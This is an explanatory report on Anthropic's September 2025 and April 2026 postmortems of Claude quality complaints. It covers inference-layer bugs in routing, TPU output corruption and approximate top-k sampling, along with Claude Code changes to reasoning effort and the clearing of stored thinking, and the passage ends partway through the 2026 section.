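# Anthropic's quality postmortems of September 2025 and April 2026

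## How a request reaches Claude, and where quality can be lost

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Twice, after weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse, it published a postmortem, a report on what failed, why, and what the company will change to prevent a repeat. Sam McAllister wrote the first, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 17, 2025), for the company. It covers three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), covers three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic says the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, did not change in either episode.

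Answers can get worse while the weights stay fixed because a good deal of machinery sits between the person typing and the model.

### Claude, Claude Code and the API

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The Claude models in these two episodes belong to three lines, which from lightest to most capable are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each line has numbered versions. Most people use them through the Claude apps, where they type a question and read a reply. Claude Code is a separate program that runs in a terminal or a code editor. It can read and edit a project's files and run commands.

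Other software reaches Claude through the API (application programming interface). A program sends a request over the internet and gets the model's output back without going through any of Anthropic's own apps. Claude Code sends its requests to the same Messages API that outside developers use. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the Agent SDK, a package that lets developers build Claude Code's working loop into their own applications. Some companies buy access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A fault in Claude Code can therefore leave a developer's own program unaffected, while a fault in the servers can affect both.

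Subscribers pay a fixed price for a limited amount of use, while API customers pay standard rates for what they use. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* lists the Pro plan at $20 a month in the United States, excluding API usage. The apps and Claude Code share the subscription's limits. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*, Pro and Max subscribers have one allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. Someone can be both a subscriber and an API customer, and if an API key is set on their computer, Claude Code bills that key instead of using the subscription. When the software wastes tokens, a subscriber runs out of allowance early and an API customer gets a larger bill. An API customer who writes the surrounding software also chooses its instructions and settings, whereas a subscriber starts with Anthropic's defaults.

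### One request, there and back

When a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the model might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again, as in the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model produces only text, so it does each of these things by writing a request to use a tool. Claude Code carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. The software that does this work around a model is called the harness. The machine-learning writer Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model, and that this helps explain why Claude Code can feel more capable than the same model in a plain chat window.

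The model keeps no memory of its own from one request to the next. Whatever it is to know about the session has to be in the text that the harness sends. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a notation that makes this easy to see. At step *k* the model receives a context *C*ₖ and generates a response *G*ₖ, and the tools return a result *R*ₖ. In a simple harness that only ever adds to the record, the next context is the three joined end to end:

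*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ⊕ *G*ₖ ⊕ *R*ₖ

Claude Code also removes text from the context. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. A bad decision about what to keep makes the model look forgetful, even though the model itself is working as before.

Three parts of what the harness sends matter later in this report. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. They cover things like how to use the tools and how long a reply should be, and a single line in them affects every request.

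Another is the reasoning effort setting, which guides how often and how deeply Claude writes out reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting is soft guidance, because current models use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines on each request whether to think and for how long. Even at max, some requests get no thinking. After a new instruction from the user, the first request usually carries most of the reasoning, and later ones that only process a tool's output may skip it. More thinking generally gives better output, but it takes longer and uses more of the subscriber's allowance, so any default is a compromise.

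The last is the stored thinking. The API returns the model's reasoning in thinking blocks, and the harness normally sends them back on later turns. Anthropic tells developers to return them unmodified, especially during tool use, because they contain the reasons for the model's actions. Without them, the context shows that the model edited a file but not why.

Prompt caching makes it faster and cheaper to resend a long history at every step. The servers keep processed input for a while so that the next request can reuse it. In a demonstration script on the same page, a first request writes 3,546 tokens to the cache and a second reads all 3,546 back. A third request, which changes only the effort level, reads none and has to write all 3,546 again, because the effort value is part of the stored prompt. Caching by itself should change only price and speed, but it gives the harness's engineers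 a reason to trim the history at certain moments, and trimming can introduce errors.

The request then leaves the harness and enters the inference layer, which consists of the servers, chips, compilers and routing that generate the response. A router picks a server, which may use Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code. Anthropic holds them all to "strict equivalence standards" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*), so that users should get the same quality from any of them. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it used over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

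On the chip, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token that could come next. The standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A low *T* concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at zero the server always picks that token. Otherwise it draws one at random, usually after discarding the least likely ones. In top-p sampling, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the first three add up to 0.995 and are kept, and the fourth is discarded. The server draws one of those three, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. An error at any of these stages (an unsuitable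 server, faulty arithmetic, a good token wrongly discarded) makes the text worse even though the model hasn't changed.

The finished text goes back to Claude Code. If the text contains a tool request, Claude Code executes it and sends the model a longer context. This loop may repeat dozens of times for a prompt like "fix the failing tests" before the programmer reads a reply.

### What counts as a silent regression

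A silent regression is a loss of quality in a running product that raises no error or alarm, whether or not anyone announced the change behind it. Quality is lost when the same kinds of request get worse results on average than before, so a single bad answer does not count. During a silent regression, the server returns complete, well-formed answers on time and the provider's monitoring shows nothing unusual, even if users are complaining loudly. An outage is different because requests fail and the resulting errors alert engineers.

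People often run this together with two other things, a change that users are not told of and a change meant to lower quality.

The bug that Anthropic shipped in Claude Code on March 26, 2026 got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic says nobody at the company knew anything was wrong.

A provider can make a change without telling users and cause no regression. For example, it might move a tenth of its traffic to another kind of chip overnight and still give answers as good as before. A regression can also be silent even when users are told of the change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and explained why in a dialog inside the product. Many users then reported a loss of quality, but it set off no alarm, so this report counts it as a silent regression.

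A change meant to lower quality would be, for example, a provider secretly swapping in a smaller model at busy hours to save on chips. This is the accusation Anthropic has denied most firmly. Its 2025 postmortem says, in a sentence InfoQ and others quoted, that the company never makes its models worse "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The change to the effort default is less clear-cut. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted that in return for much shorter waits. Lower quality was a known effect of the change rather than its aim, though that distinction may not matter much to an affected subscriber.

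### Why the same prompt gives different answers

It can be hard to tell whether quality has fallen, because Claude's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The most obvious reason is that if the server picks each token at random, two runs of the same prompt will soon produce different text.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. Even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic", according to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the main cause in open-source inference software. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds. Thinking Machines' *Defeating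 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that a user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. The rounding differences are tiny, but where two tokens nearly tie they can change which one is chosen, and all later text then builds on a different word. In the company's test, one prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero gave 80 different completions, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Nothing in this mechanism favours worse answers.

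*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect a model's responses. It reports the largest effect in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

These small differences can grow over the many steps a coding agent takes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose fixes are checked by automated tests. They tested three open-weight models in twelve set-ups in total and ran each set-up ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

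The study also measured how consistently an agent solves the same task, which is more useful to someone with only one task to do. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So on roughly 37% of tasks, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For Devstral-2, the strongest model in the study, that share was about 27%. None of the study's three models was a Claude model. The stronger Claude models are probably more consistent, but there is no reason to think their results never vary.

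A single failure is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose Claude Code normally solves 80% of tasks of a certain kind, and a fault would cut that to 70%. The probability of failure is then 30% with the fault and 20% without it, so seeing one failure multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.5. If 100,000 users unaffected by any fault each try five such tasks, and the outcomes are independent, about 32 users will see all five fail by chance (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) and have good reason to post about it.

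A user can also see a real decline, not just a run of bad luck, when Anthropic has changed nothing. Anthropic notes that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer, and a project that has grown for a month is harder to work on than it was at the start. This makes it hard for users to tell whether Anthropic caused a decline. Anthropic had similar trouble in March 2026, when it found the complaints "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

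### The two episodes in outline

The first episode lasted about six weeks, based on dates in the postmortem and in the public log Anthropic kept at the time, *Model output quality* (2025).

- **August 5, 2025:** the first bug starts to affect a small share of requests to Sonnet 4.
- **August 25–26:** two more bugs enter service.
- **August 29–31:** the first bug spreads to many more requests, and complaints jump.
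- **September 2–4:** the first fixes go out.
- **September 9:** Anthropic reports two bugs resolved and denies that it ever degrades quality intentionally.
- **September 12:** it says that it has found the root causes and put mitigations in place.
- **September 17:** it publishes the postmortem. The last corrections finish rolling out the next day.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the complaints in the second episode lasted six weeks, while *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, says they lasted two months.

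- **March 4, 2026:** Anthropic makes the first of three changes to Claude Code. It begins to investigate complaints early the same month.
- **March 26:** it ships the second change.
- **April 7:** it reverses the first.
- **April 10:** it fixes the second.
- **April 16:** it ships the third, together with a new model, Opus 4.7.
- **April 20:** it reverses the third.
- **April 23:** it publishes the postmortem and resets usage limits for all subscribers.

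## The three infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025

All three 2025 bugs were in the inference layer. The routing bug sent requests to the wrong servers. The output-corruption bug gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. The top-k bug discarded good tokens just before the server selected the next token. All three were active from August 26 to September 2, and the overlap made each one harder to find.

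### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was extending Sonnet 4's window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, which *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) says is enough for a codebase of over 75,000 lines. Anthropic set up separate servers for very long requests. On August 5, before the feature was public, the router began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers, and the answers got worse.

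At first, the bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds saw much less misrouting. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The starting dates fit the explanation. Misrouting on Bedrock began on August 12, the day AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) announced the long window. On Vertex AI it began on August 27, a day after the long window became available there.

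Anthropic has not explained why a server set up for long texts would answer short ones badly. One possible cause is a method developers use to extend some open models to longer texts, which rescales the numbers that encode each token's position. Common open-source serving programs apply the same rescaling to every request, however short, and this can worsen the model's answers to short texts. Anthropic's servers may have done something similar, but this is a guess.

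The percentages also don't show how unevenly the harm was distributed. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that after a server handles a request, follow-ups will probably go to the same server. A likely reason is prompt caching, since a server that already holds the processed conversation can continue it with less computation. Suppose each person sends 50 requests. If the router picks a server independently for every request and misroutes 0.8% of them, the chance that a given person encounters the bug at least once is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. If everyone instead stays on the server that handled their first request, only 0.8% of people encounter the bug, but it affects all 50 of their requests.

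| Share misrouted | Bad requests in total | Without sticky routing | With fully sticky routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 400 | about 330 people, most of them once | 8 people, 50 times each |
| 16% | 8,000 | practically all 1,000 people, about 8 times each | 160 people, 50 times each |

Sticky routing doesn't change the total number of bad requests, but it can give one developer many bad responses in an afternoon while a colleague on the same plan notices nothing, and their reports will contradict each other.

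About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server type, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. Independent routing would probably have produced a higher share, because Claude Code can send dozens of requests for a single prompt, and someone who sends 500 requests with an independent 0.8% risk on each has a 98% chance of at least one being misrouted. The lower figure fits a bug that affected fewer people, but more often. Anthropic has not published how many misrouted messages the affected users had, so the 30% includes everyone from users with one poor reply to users with several ruined sessions.

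Anthropic corrected the routing logic and began deploying the fix on September 4. The rollout finished on its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. Misrouting on Vertex AI lasted until September 16, so it evidently continued at a very low level until the fix was fully deployed. For its own platform, Anthropic gives September 4 as the end of the bug and provides no figure for misrouting during the twelve days of rollout that followed.

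### Foreign characters and broken code

On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. As a result, an optimisation meant to make the servers run faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The postmortem gives the example of "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of a response. The fault also produced obvious syntax errors in code.

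Top-p sampling normally excludes such tokens, but it did not help here because the error occurred before that step. Suppose a Thai word has a true probability of one in a million at some point in an English sentence. A top-p threshold of 0.99 would exclude it. If the fault raises its probability to 0.3, the word becomes one of the most likely candidates and passes the filter.

The corruption affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic has not said what percentage of requests this bug affected, only that a small subset of users might have seen something like the Thai greeting.

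The output-corruption bug was almost certainly the first of the three that Anthropic made public, though it did not yet describe it in these terms. On August 29 it posted a notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), about reduced quality in Opus 4.1 between 17:30 UTC on August 25 and 02:00 UTC on August 28. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs its models, and had already reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called it a "botched upgrade" that had caused 56.5 hours of real degradation. The models and dates in the notice match those of the output-corruption bug, and the postmortem names no other bug in the Opus 4 models.

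The two accounts differ slightly on Opus 4. According to the August 29 notice, Anthropic was still rolling back the change for that model, but the postmortem gives August 28 as the date the corruption ended. The notice also omits Sonnet 4, which kept producing corrupted output for five days after Anthropic fixed Opus 4.1. Anthropic may not yet have known that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test can easily detect Thai letters in an English answer, but it would miss a wrong English word, which the same kind of error could also produce.

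### Why losing one token matters

The top-k bug involved two separate faults, each of which sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, under the name nucleus sampling, and explained why to cut that list. Tens of thousands of the tokens that a model scores are poor choices. Each is unlikely, but if 50,000 of them each have a probability of one in a million, the server will pick one about once in every twenty draws. Top-p sampling removes this "unreliable tail" and keeps a pool of usually between one and a thousand candidates.

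The probabilities of the tokens left in the pool no longer add up to 1, so the server rescales them. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives the rule. If *S* is the set of tokens that remain, each token *i* in *S* gets the new probability

*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ, with the sum taken over all tokens *j* in *S*,

and every other token gets zero.

When the server loses a token by mistake, the same rule spreads that token's probability over the remaining ones. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and the first is lost, the other three add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The server then picks the second token 62.5% of the time instead of 25%, and at temperature zero it picks that token every time.

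In that example the replacement might still be a reasonable word, but the damage is worse when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it might be with a closing bracket or a variable name. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002, dropping the first token rescales the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A token that had a 1.2% chance is now chosen 60% of the time, and it is probably wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the bug as the system selecting lower-quality responses too often. More precisely, the server chose a worse token at some point and the model continued from there, rather than the server choosing between whole responses.

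### The precision mismatch and the December workaround

Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Engineers deployed a workaround, which stayed in place for eight months.

The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities of the next token in bf16, which uses 16 bits for each number, while the more precise fp32 uses 32. A tutorial from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, illustrates the difference with 1.00390625, which fp32 can hold exactly. bf16 has too few bits to store its last binary digit. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, TPUs round such a number to the nearest value that bf16 can hold, or to the "even" one if the number is exactly halfway between two values. 1.00390625 is exactly halfway, so it becomes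 1.

The part of the TPU that does this kind of arithmetic works natively in fp32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into the chip's machine instructions, can therefore save time by doing some operations in fp32 even where the program specifies bf16. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default. Its comment in Google's source code reads "Allows xla to increase the output precision of floating point operations."

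Extra precision is harmless in most calculations, but it becomes a problem when two steps need the same value and only one of them has the extra digits. As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which bf16 stores as roughly 0.4004. One step calculates the highest probability in fp32 and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps only the tokens that reach this maximum, but it compares them in bf16. The most likely token now has a probability of 0.4004, which is below the maximum, so this step removes it.

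By August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had traced the error to the compiler setting. A change they merged on August 11 included a short program that reproduced it. The error was the documented behaviour of that setting, not the compiler bug they had taken it for. They then rewrote the sampling code, which chooses tokens, to remove the mismatch and to handle probabilities near the top-p threshold better. Since the rewrite appeared to fix the cause of the vanishing tokens, they also took out the December workaround.

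The postmortem dates the deployment of this code to August 25 in its summary of the bug but to August 26 in its detailed explanation. The status page also lists August 26 as the start of the problem.

### The fault that the workaround had hidden

The rewrite fixed the precision problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in an operation called approximate top-k, and that fault began to affect answers once the workaround was gone.

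To apply top-p sampling, a server has to find the most probable tokens. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow on a TPU. It is also harder for Anthropic's models, which are too large for one chip. Each model is spread over dozens of chips or more, so a sort has to compare numbers stored on different chips. A top-k operation avoids the full sort by returning only the *k* largest values.

Even that is slow if the result has to be exact. TPUs are built mainly to multiply matrices and have much less capacity for comparisons. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues calculated in *TPU-KNN* (2022) that in a typical search task, a TPU v4 could run only four simple instructions for each value before they slowed down the whole computation. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues measured in *Faster Approx. Top-K* (2025) how long a top-k takes in a different part of a language model. On a TPU v5e, an exact top-k took 27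 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the values, and the approximate version took 9 times as long.

Chern and colleagues designed the approximate version, which divides the values into buckets, keeps only the largest value in each, and sorts those few. A value gets lost if a larger one happens to be in the same bucket, so more buckets mean fewer losses. For a target recall *r*, the share of the true top *k* that the operation should find on average, their formula puts the number of buckets *L* at about

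*L* ≈ (*k* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, noted that the company's published code samples show JAX, a Python library for this kind of computing, in its serving layer. JAX's documentation lists a default target of 0.95. For the top 50 tokens at that target, the formula gives 49/0.05, or 980 buckets.

This method's errors fall almost entirely on the less probable tokens. If tokens land in buckets at random, the token ranked *j* survives when no higher-ranked token shares its bucket, which has a probability of about (1 − 1/*L*)ʲ⁻¹. With 980 buckets, the fiftieth token survives about 95% of the time and the second about 99.9% of the time. The first always survives because no larger value can displace it. Anthropic had considered the approximation safe because it expected inaccuracies only among the least probable tokens, where they should hardly affect quality. Samaga and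 colleagues likewise cite research in which language models generally tolerate such approximations well.

A correct version of approximate top-k cannot lose the most probable token, so the loss came from a fault in the compiled code, not from the method's normal error. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely incorrect results on TPUs. Anthropic's engineers sent the XLA team at Google, which had developed the algorithm, a short program that showed the fault. The same program gave the right answer on a CPU.

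The fault was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. This is probably because a compiler like XLA merges neighbouring operations into one unit to save time. Adding a line to inspect an intermediate result can change what the compiler merges, which may remove the faulty machine code. The fault also depended on batch size, which changes with how busy the server is, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

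Roune, who led the software work for Google's TPU v3, classifies the fault as an "intermittent correctness bug" and considers this the worst class of AI software bug. The system returns no error, and its results are wrong only some of the time. Roune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler's, and suggests that approximate top-k was a new operation that had not been tested enough. However, Chern and colleagues had released it in 2022, three years earlier.

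Anthropic first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. It later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fit the same pattern and rolled back the code for that model on September 12. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Bedrock and Vertex AI were again unaffected.

A rollback alone would have left the servers depending on the December workaround. The engineers found that exact top-k no longer had a heavy speed penalty, so Anthropic switched to it. The company also moved more operations to fp32 to keep the steps consistent, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Meanwhile, it worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler. For API customers who set their own top-p threshold, exact top-k can slightly change which tokens near the threshold are included, and in rare cases they may get better results by adjusting that setting.

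### Which models had which bugs

Most users could not have known there were three bugs, and their experience depended on the model they used. The dates below are for Anthropic's own platform.

| Model | Routing | Output corruption | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | August 25 to September 2 | suspected, not reproduced |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | no | August 25 to 28 | no |
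| Haiku 3.5 | no | no | August 26 to September 4 |
| Opus 3 | no | no | probable, until September 12 |

The bugs affected Sonnet 4 the most. On August 31, its users could encounter both misrouting and corrupted output, and possibly the top-k bug as well. Only the top-k bug affected Haiku 3.5, and none of the three affected Opus 4.1 in September.

On September 9 Anthropic was still monitoring reports of degradation in Opus 4.1, although the only bug it has identified in that model ended on August 28. The postmortem does not give a cause for these reports, which may have come from ordinary variation or from people describing what they had seen in August.

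### From two announced issues to three

The number of bugs appeared to grow as Anthropic updated its status page during September, partly because of how the company grouped them.

On September 9 Anthropic announced that it had resolved two issues. The first, the routing bug, had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. The second had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic described the causes only as "bugs" and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, pointed out that these issues were in addition to the fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic had already reported in August. Anthropic had thus disclosed three problems across the two notices, but the September 9 notice did not list them together.

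At 18:30 UTC on September 12, Anthropic added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. The second issue must therefore be the top-k bug, the only one the postmortem links to Opus 3. Ten minutes later, the company announced its mitigations and said it saw no ongoing issues. The corrected routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until four days later.

Anthropic published the postmortem on September 17 and marked the incident as resolved. Only the postmortem described all three bugs together, and it added that the output corruption had affected Sonnet 4 as well as the two Opus models. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised in a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ. "It's been a rough summer for us, reliability wise," he wrote, adding that there had already been capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. So some users had an unreliable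 service before most of these bugs appeared.

Between the two announcements, Anthropic also became less sure that the second issue had affected Sonnet 4. On September 9 it said that the issue had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. In the postmortem it confirmed the top-k bug only for Haiku 3.5 and said it believed the bug could have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its engineers had investigated extensively but could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4.

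A failed attempt to reproduce the bug is weak evidence that it was absent, because it appeared only under certain batch sizes and configurations and could disappear when engineers looked for it. But Sonnet 4 had two confirmed bugs during the same days, and either could have caused the complaints that first pointed to a problem with the model.

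## The three Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Anthropic traced the 2026 complaints to three changes in Claude Code. By its account, the problems came from what the harness sent to the servers, which worked properly, unlike in 2025, when they mishandled requests. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort. It then introduced a bug that withheld most of Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Finally, it added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to write less.

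### Medium effort by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the model's default effort in Claude Code to high. In the launch post, Anthropic warned that the model often thinks more deeply than its predecessors, which helps on hard problems but can add cost and delay on simple ones. Anthropic recommended medium effort if the model was overthinking. Users soon reported that at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

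Thinking is slow and expensive because the model produces it one token at a time, like the rest of its output. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic bills thinking at the same rate as the text and tool requests that follow. For Sonnet 4.6 that rate is $15 per million tokens, so 10,000 tokens of thinking cost 15 cents, as much as rereading 500,000 tokens of conversation from the cache. If the server produces 50 tokens a second, those 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes. Anthropic tells subscribers that thinking counts against their allowance instead of being billed by the token.

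Medium effort was slightly less intelligent but faster in Anthropic's tests, and it avoided the occasional very long wait. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called it "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users" on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. Cherny dated the change to March 3, but the postmortem dates it to March 4, the day Anthropic's release notes announced medium effort for Opus 4.6.

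The dialog that explained the change also let users opt out, and the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. The same release brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort to high for one turn. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a March 6 post on X in which Cherny said that users could change the setting at any time and that it would persist into later sessions. Anthropic later added notices at startup and a selector in the prompt area.

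Most users stayed on medium anyway, perhaps because they were content with it, though people often keep a default without having chosen it. In the Hacker News thread, the user richardjennings told Cherny that the change had gone unnoticed until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that repairing the results took perhaps a day. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

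Raising the effort in the middle of a session also makes the cached conversation unusable on most models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. If someone noticed poor work two hours into a session and switched to high, Claude Code usually had to reprocess the whole conversation before they got any extra thinking.

### When the default went back up

According to the postmortem, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after customers said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

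The release notes describe a narrower change on that day. Version 2.1.94 raised the default from medium to high for Team and Enterprise customers, people using Claude Code with an API key, and those who reach Claude through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry. The entry does not include Pro or Max subscribers. The notes for version 2.1.117, dated April 22, list the default for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as "now high (was medium)". Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), a digest of that week's releases, repeats this entry.

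The April 7 date seems right for business and API-key customers but about two weeks too early for individual subscribers. The release notes are more specific than the postmortem, and they fit what Cherny wrote in early April about a plan to test high effort for Teams and Enterprise users. The postmortem doesn't mention the later date. It says all three issues were resolved by April 20 with version 2.1.116, one version before the change for Pro and Max.

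The start of the medium default is also less clear than the postmortem suggests. The March 4 release notes mention it only for Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6. Later entries raise the default from medium for Pro, Enterprise and API-key users, and for Sonnet 4.6, so it must have been set to medium for them at some point, but the entries don't give a date. By April 23, when the postmortem appeared, the default for every user was xhigh on Opus 4.7 and high on all other models.

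### The cost of returning after an hour

On March 26, Anthropic changed what Claude Code sends when someone returns to an old session, so that returning would be faster and cheaper.

Cherny explained the problem in a reply to the Hacker News user 6keZbCECT2uB. In an active conversation of *N* messages, the server reads all but the newest one from the cache. After an idle hour the cache is gone, and the server has to process all *N* when the next message arrives. Cherny's extreme case was a conversation of 900,000 tokens. At the prices Anthropic lists for Sonnet 4.6, reading that many tokens from the cache costs 27 cents, while writing them to a one-hour cache costs $5.40. One such message would therefore use up a large part of the allowance on a $20-a-month plan.

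Anthropic had first tried advising users on social media and adding a tip inside the product that recommended the /clear command, which starts a new conversation. It then tested leaving an idle conversation's old tool results, old messages, or old thinking out of the request, and found that leaving out the thinking worked best.

Removing text from a conversation normally invalidates the cache, but after an idle hour the cache has already expired. Claude Code could therefore remove the old thinking once, send a shorter request, and cache the shortened history.

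To do this, the engineers used an existing API feature that lets a program ask the server to clear old thinking before the model sees the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, a setting called "keep" is the number of recent turns whose thinking the server preserves. On Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the server preserves all thinking by default, but Claude Code set "keep" to 1. The older reasoning stayed in Claude Code's own copy of the conversation, but Claude no longer received it.

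The instruction was meant to apply to one request, but a bug made Claude Code attach it to every request until the program exited.

Anthropic calls this a corner case because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but some people use such sessions routinely. The day after the postmortem, Willison had eleven of them open and had already closed dozens more that week. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

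### A session with ten thinking blocks

Suppose a programmer has worked with Claude for ten turns, each of which produced one thinking block. Block 3 contains the reason for choosing one database library over another, and block 10 contains a plan for moving the code to the chosen library. After a lunch break of more than an hour, the programmer sends an eleventh message.

Claude Code sends the server a request to keep only the latest block, so the server removes blocks 1 to 9 and Claude sees block 10. This is what Anthropic intended, and Claude still has the plan. It thinks again, producing block 11, and starts to edit files.

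The fault first affects the twelfth message. Claude Code should now send blocks 10 and 11, but it again requests only the latest one, so block 10 is lost, along with the plan it contained. The table shows which blocks Claude has at the start of each turn. It assumes that the intended design would leave out blocks 1 to 9 permanently and keep all later ones, since restoring the early blocks would invalidate the new cache.

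| Turn | No clearing at all | Intended clearing | What the bug did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | blocks 1–10 | block 10 | block 10 |
| 12 | blocks 1–11 | blocks 10–11 | block 11 |
| 13 | blocks 1–12 | blocks 10–12 | block 12 |
| 20 | blocks 1–19 | blocks 10–19 | block 19 |

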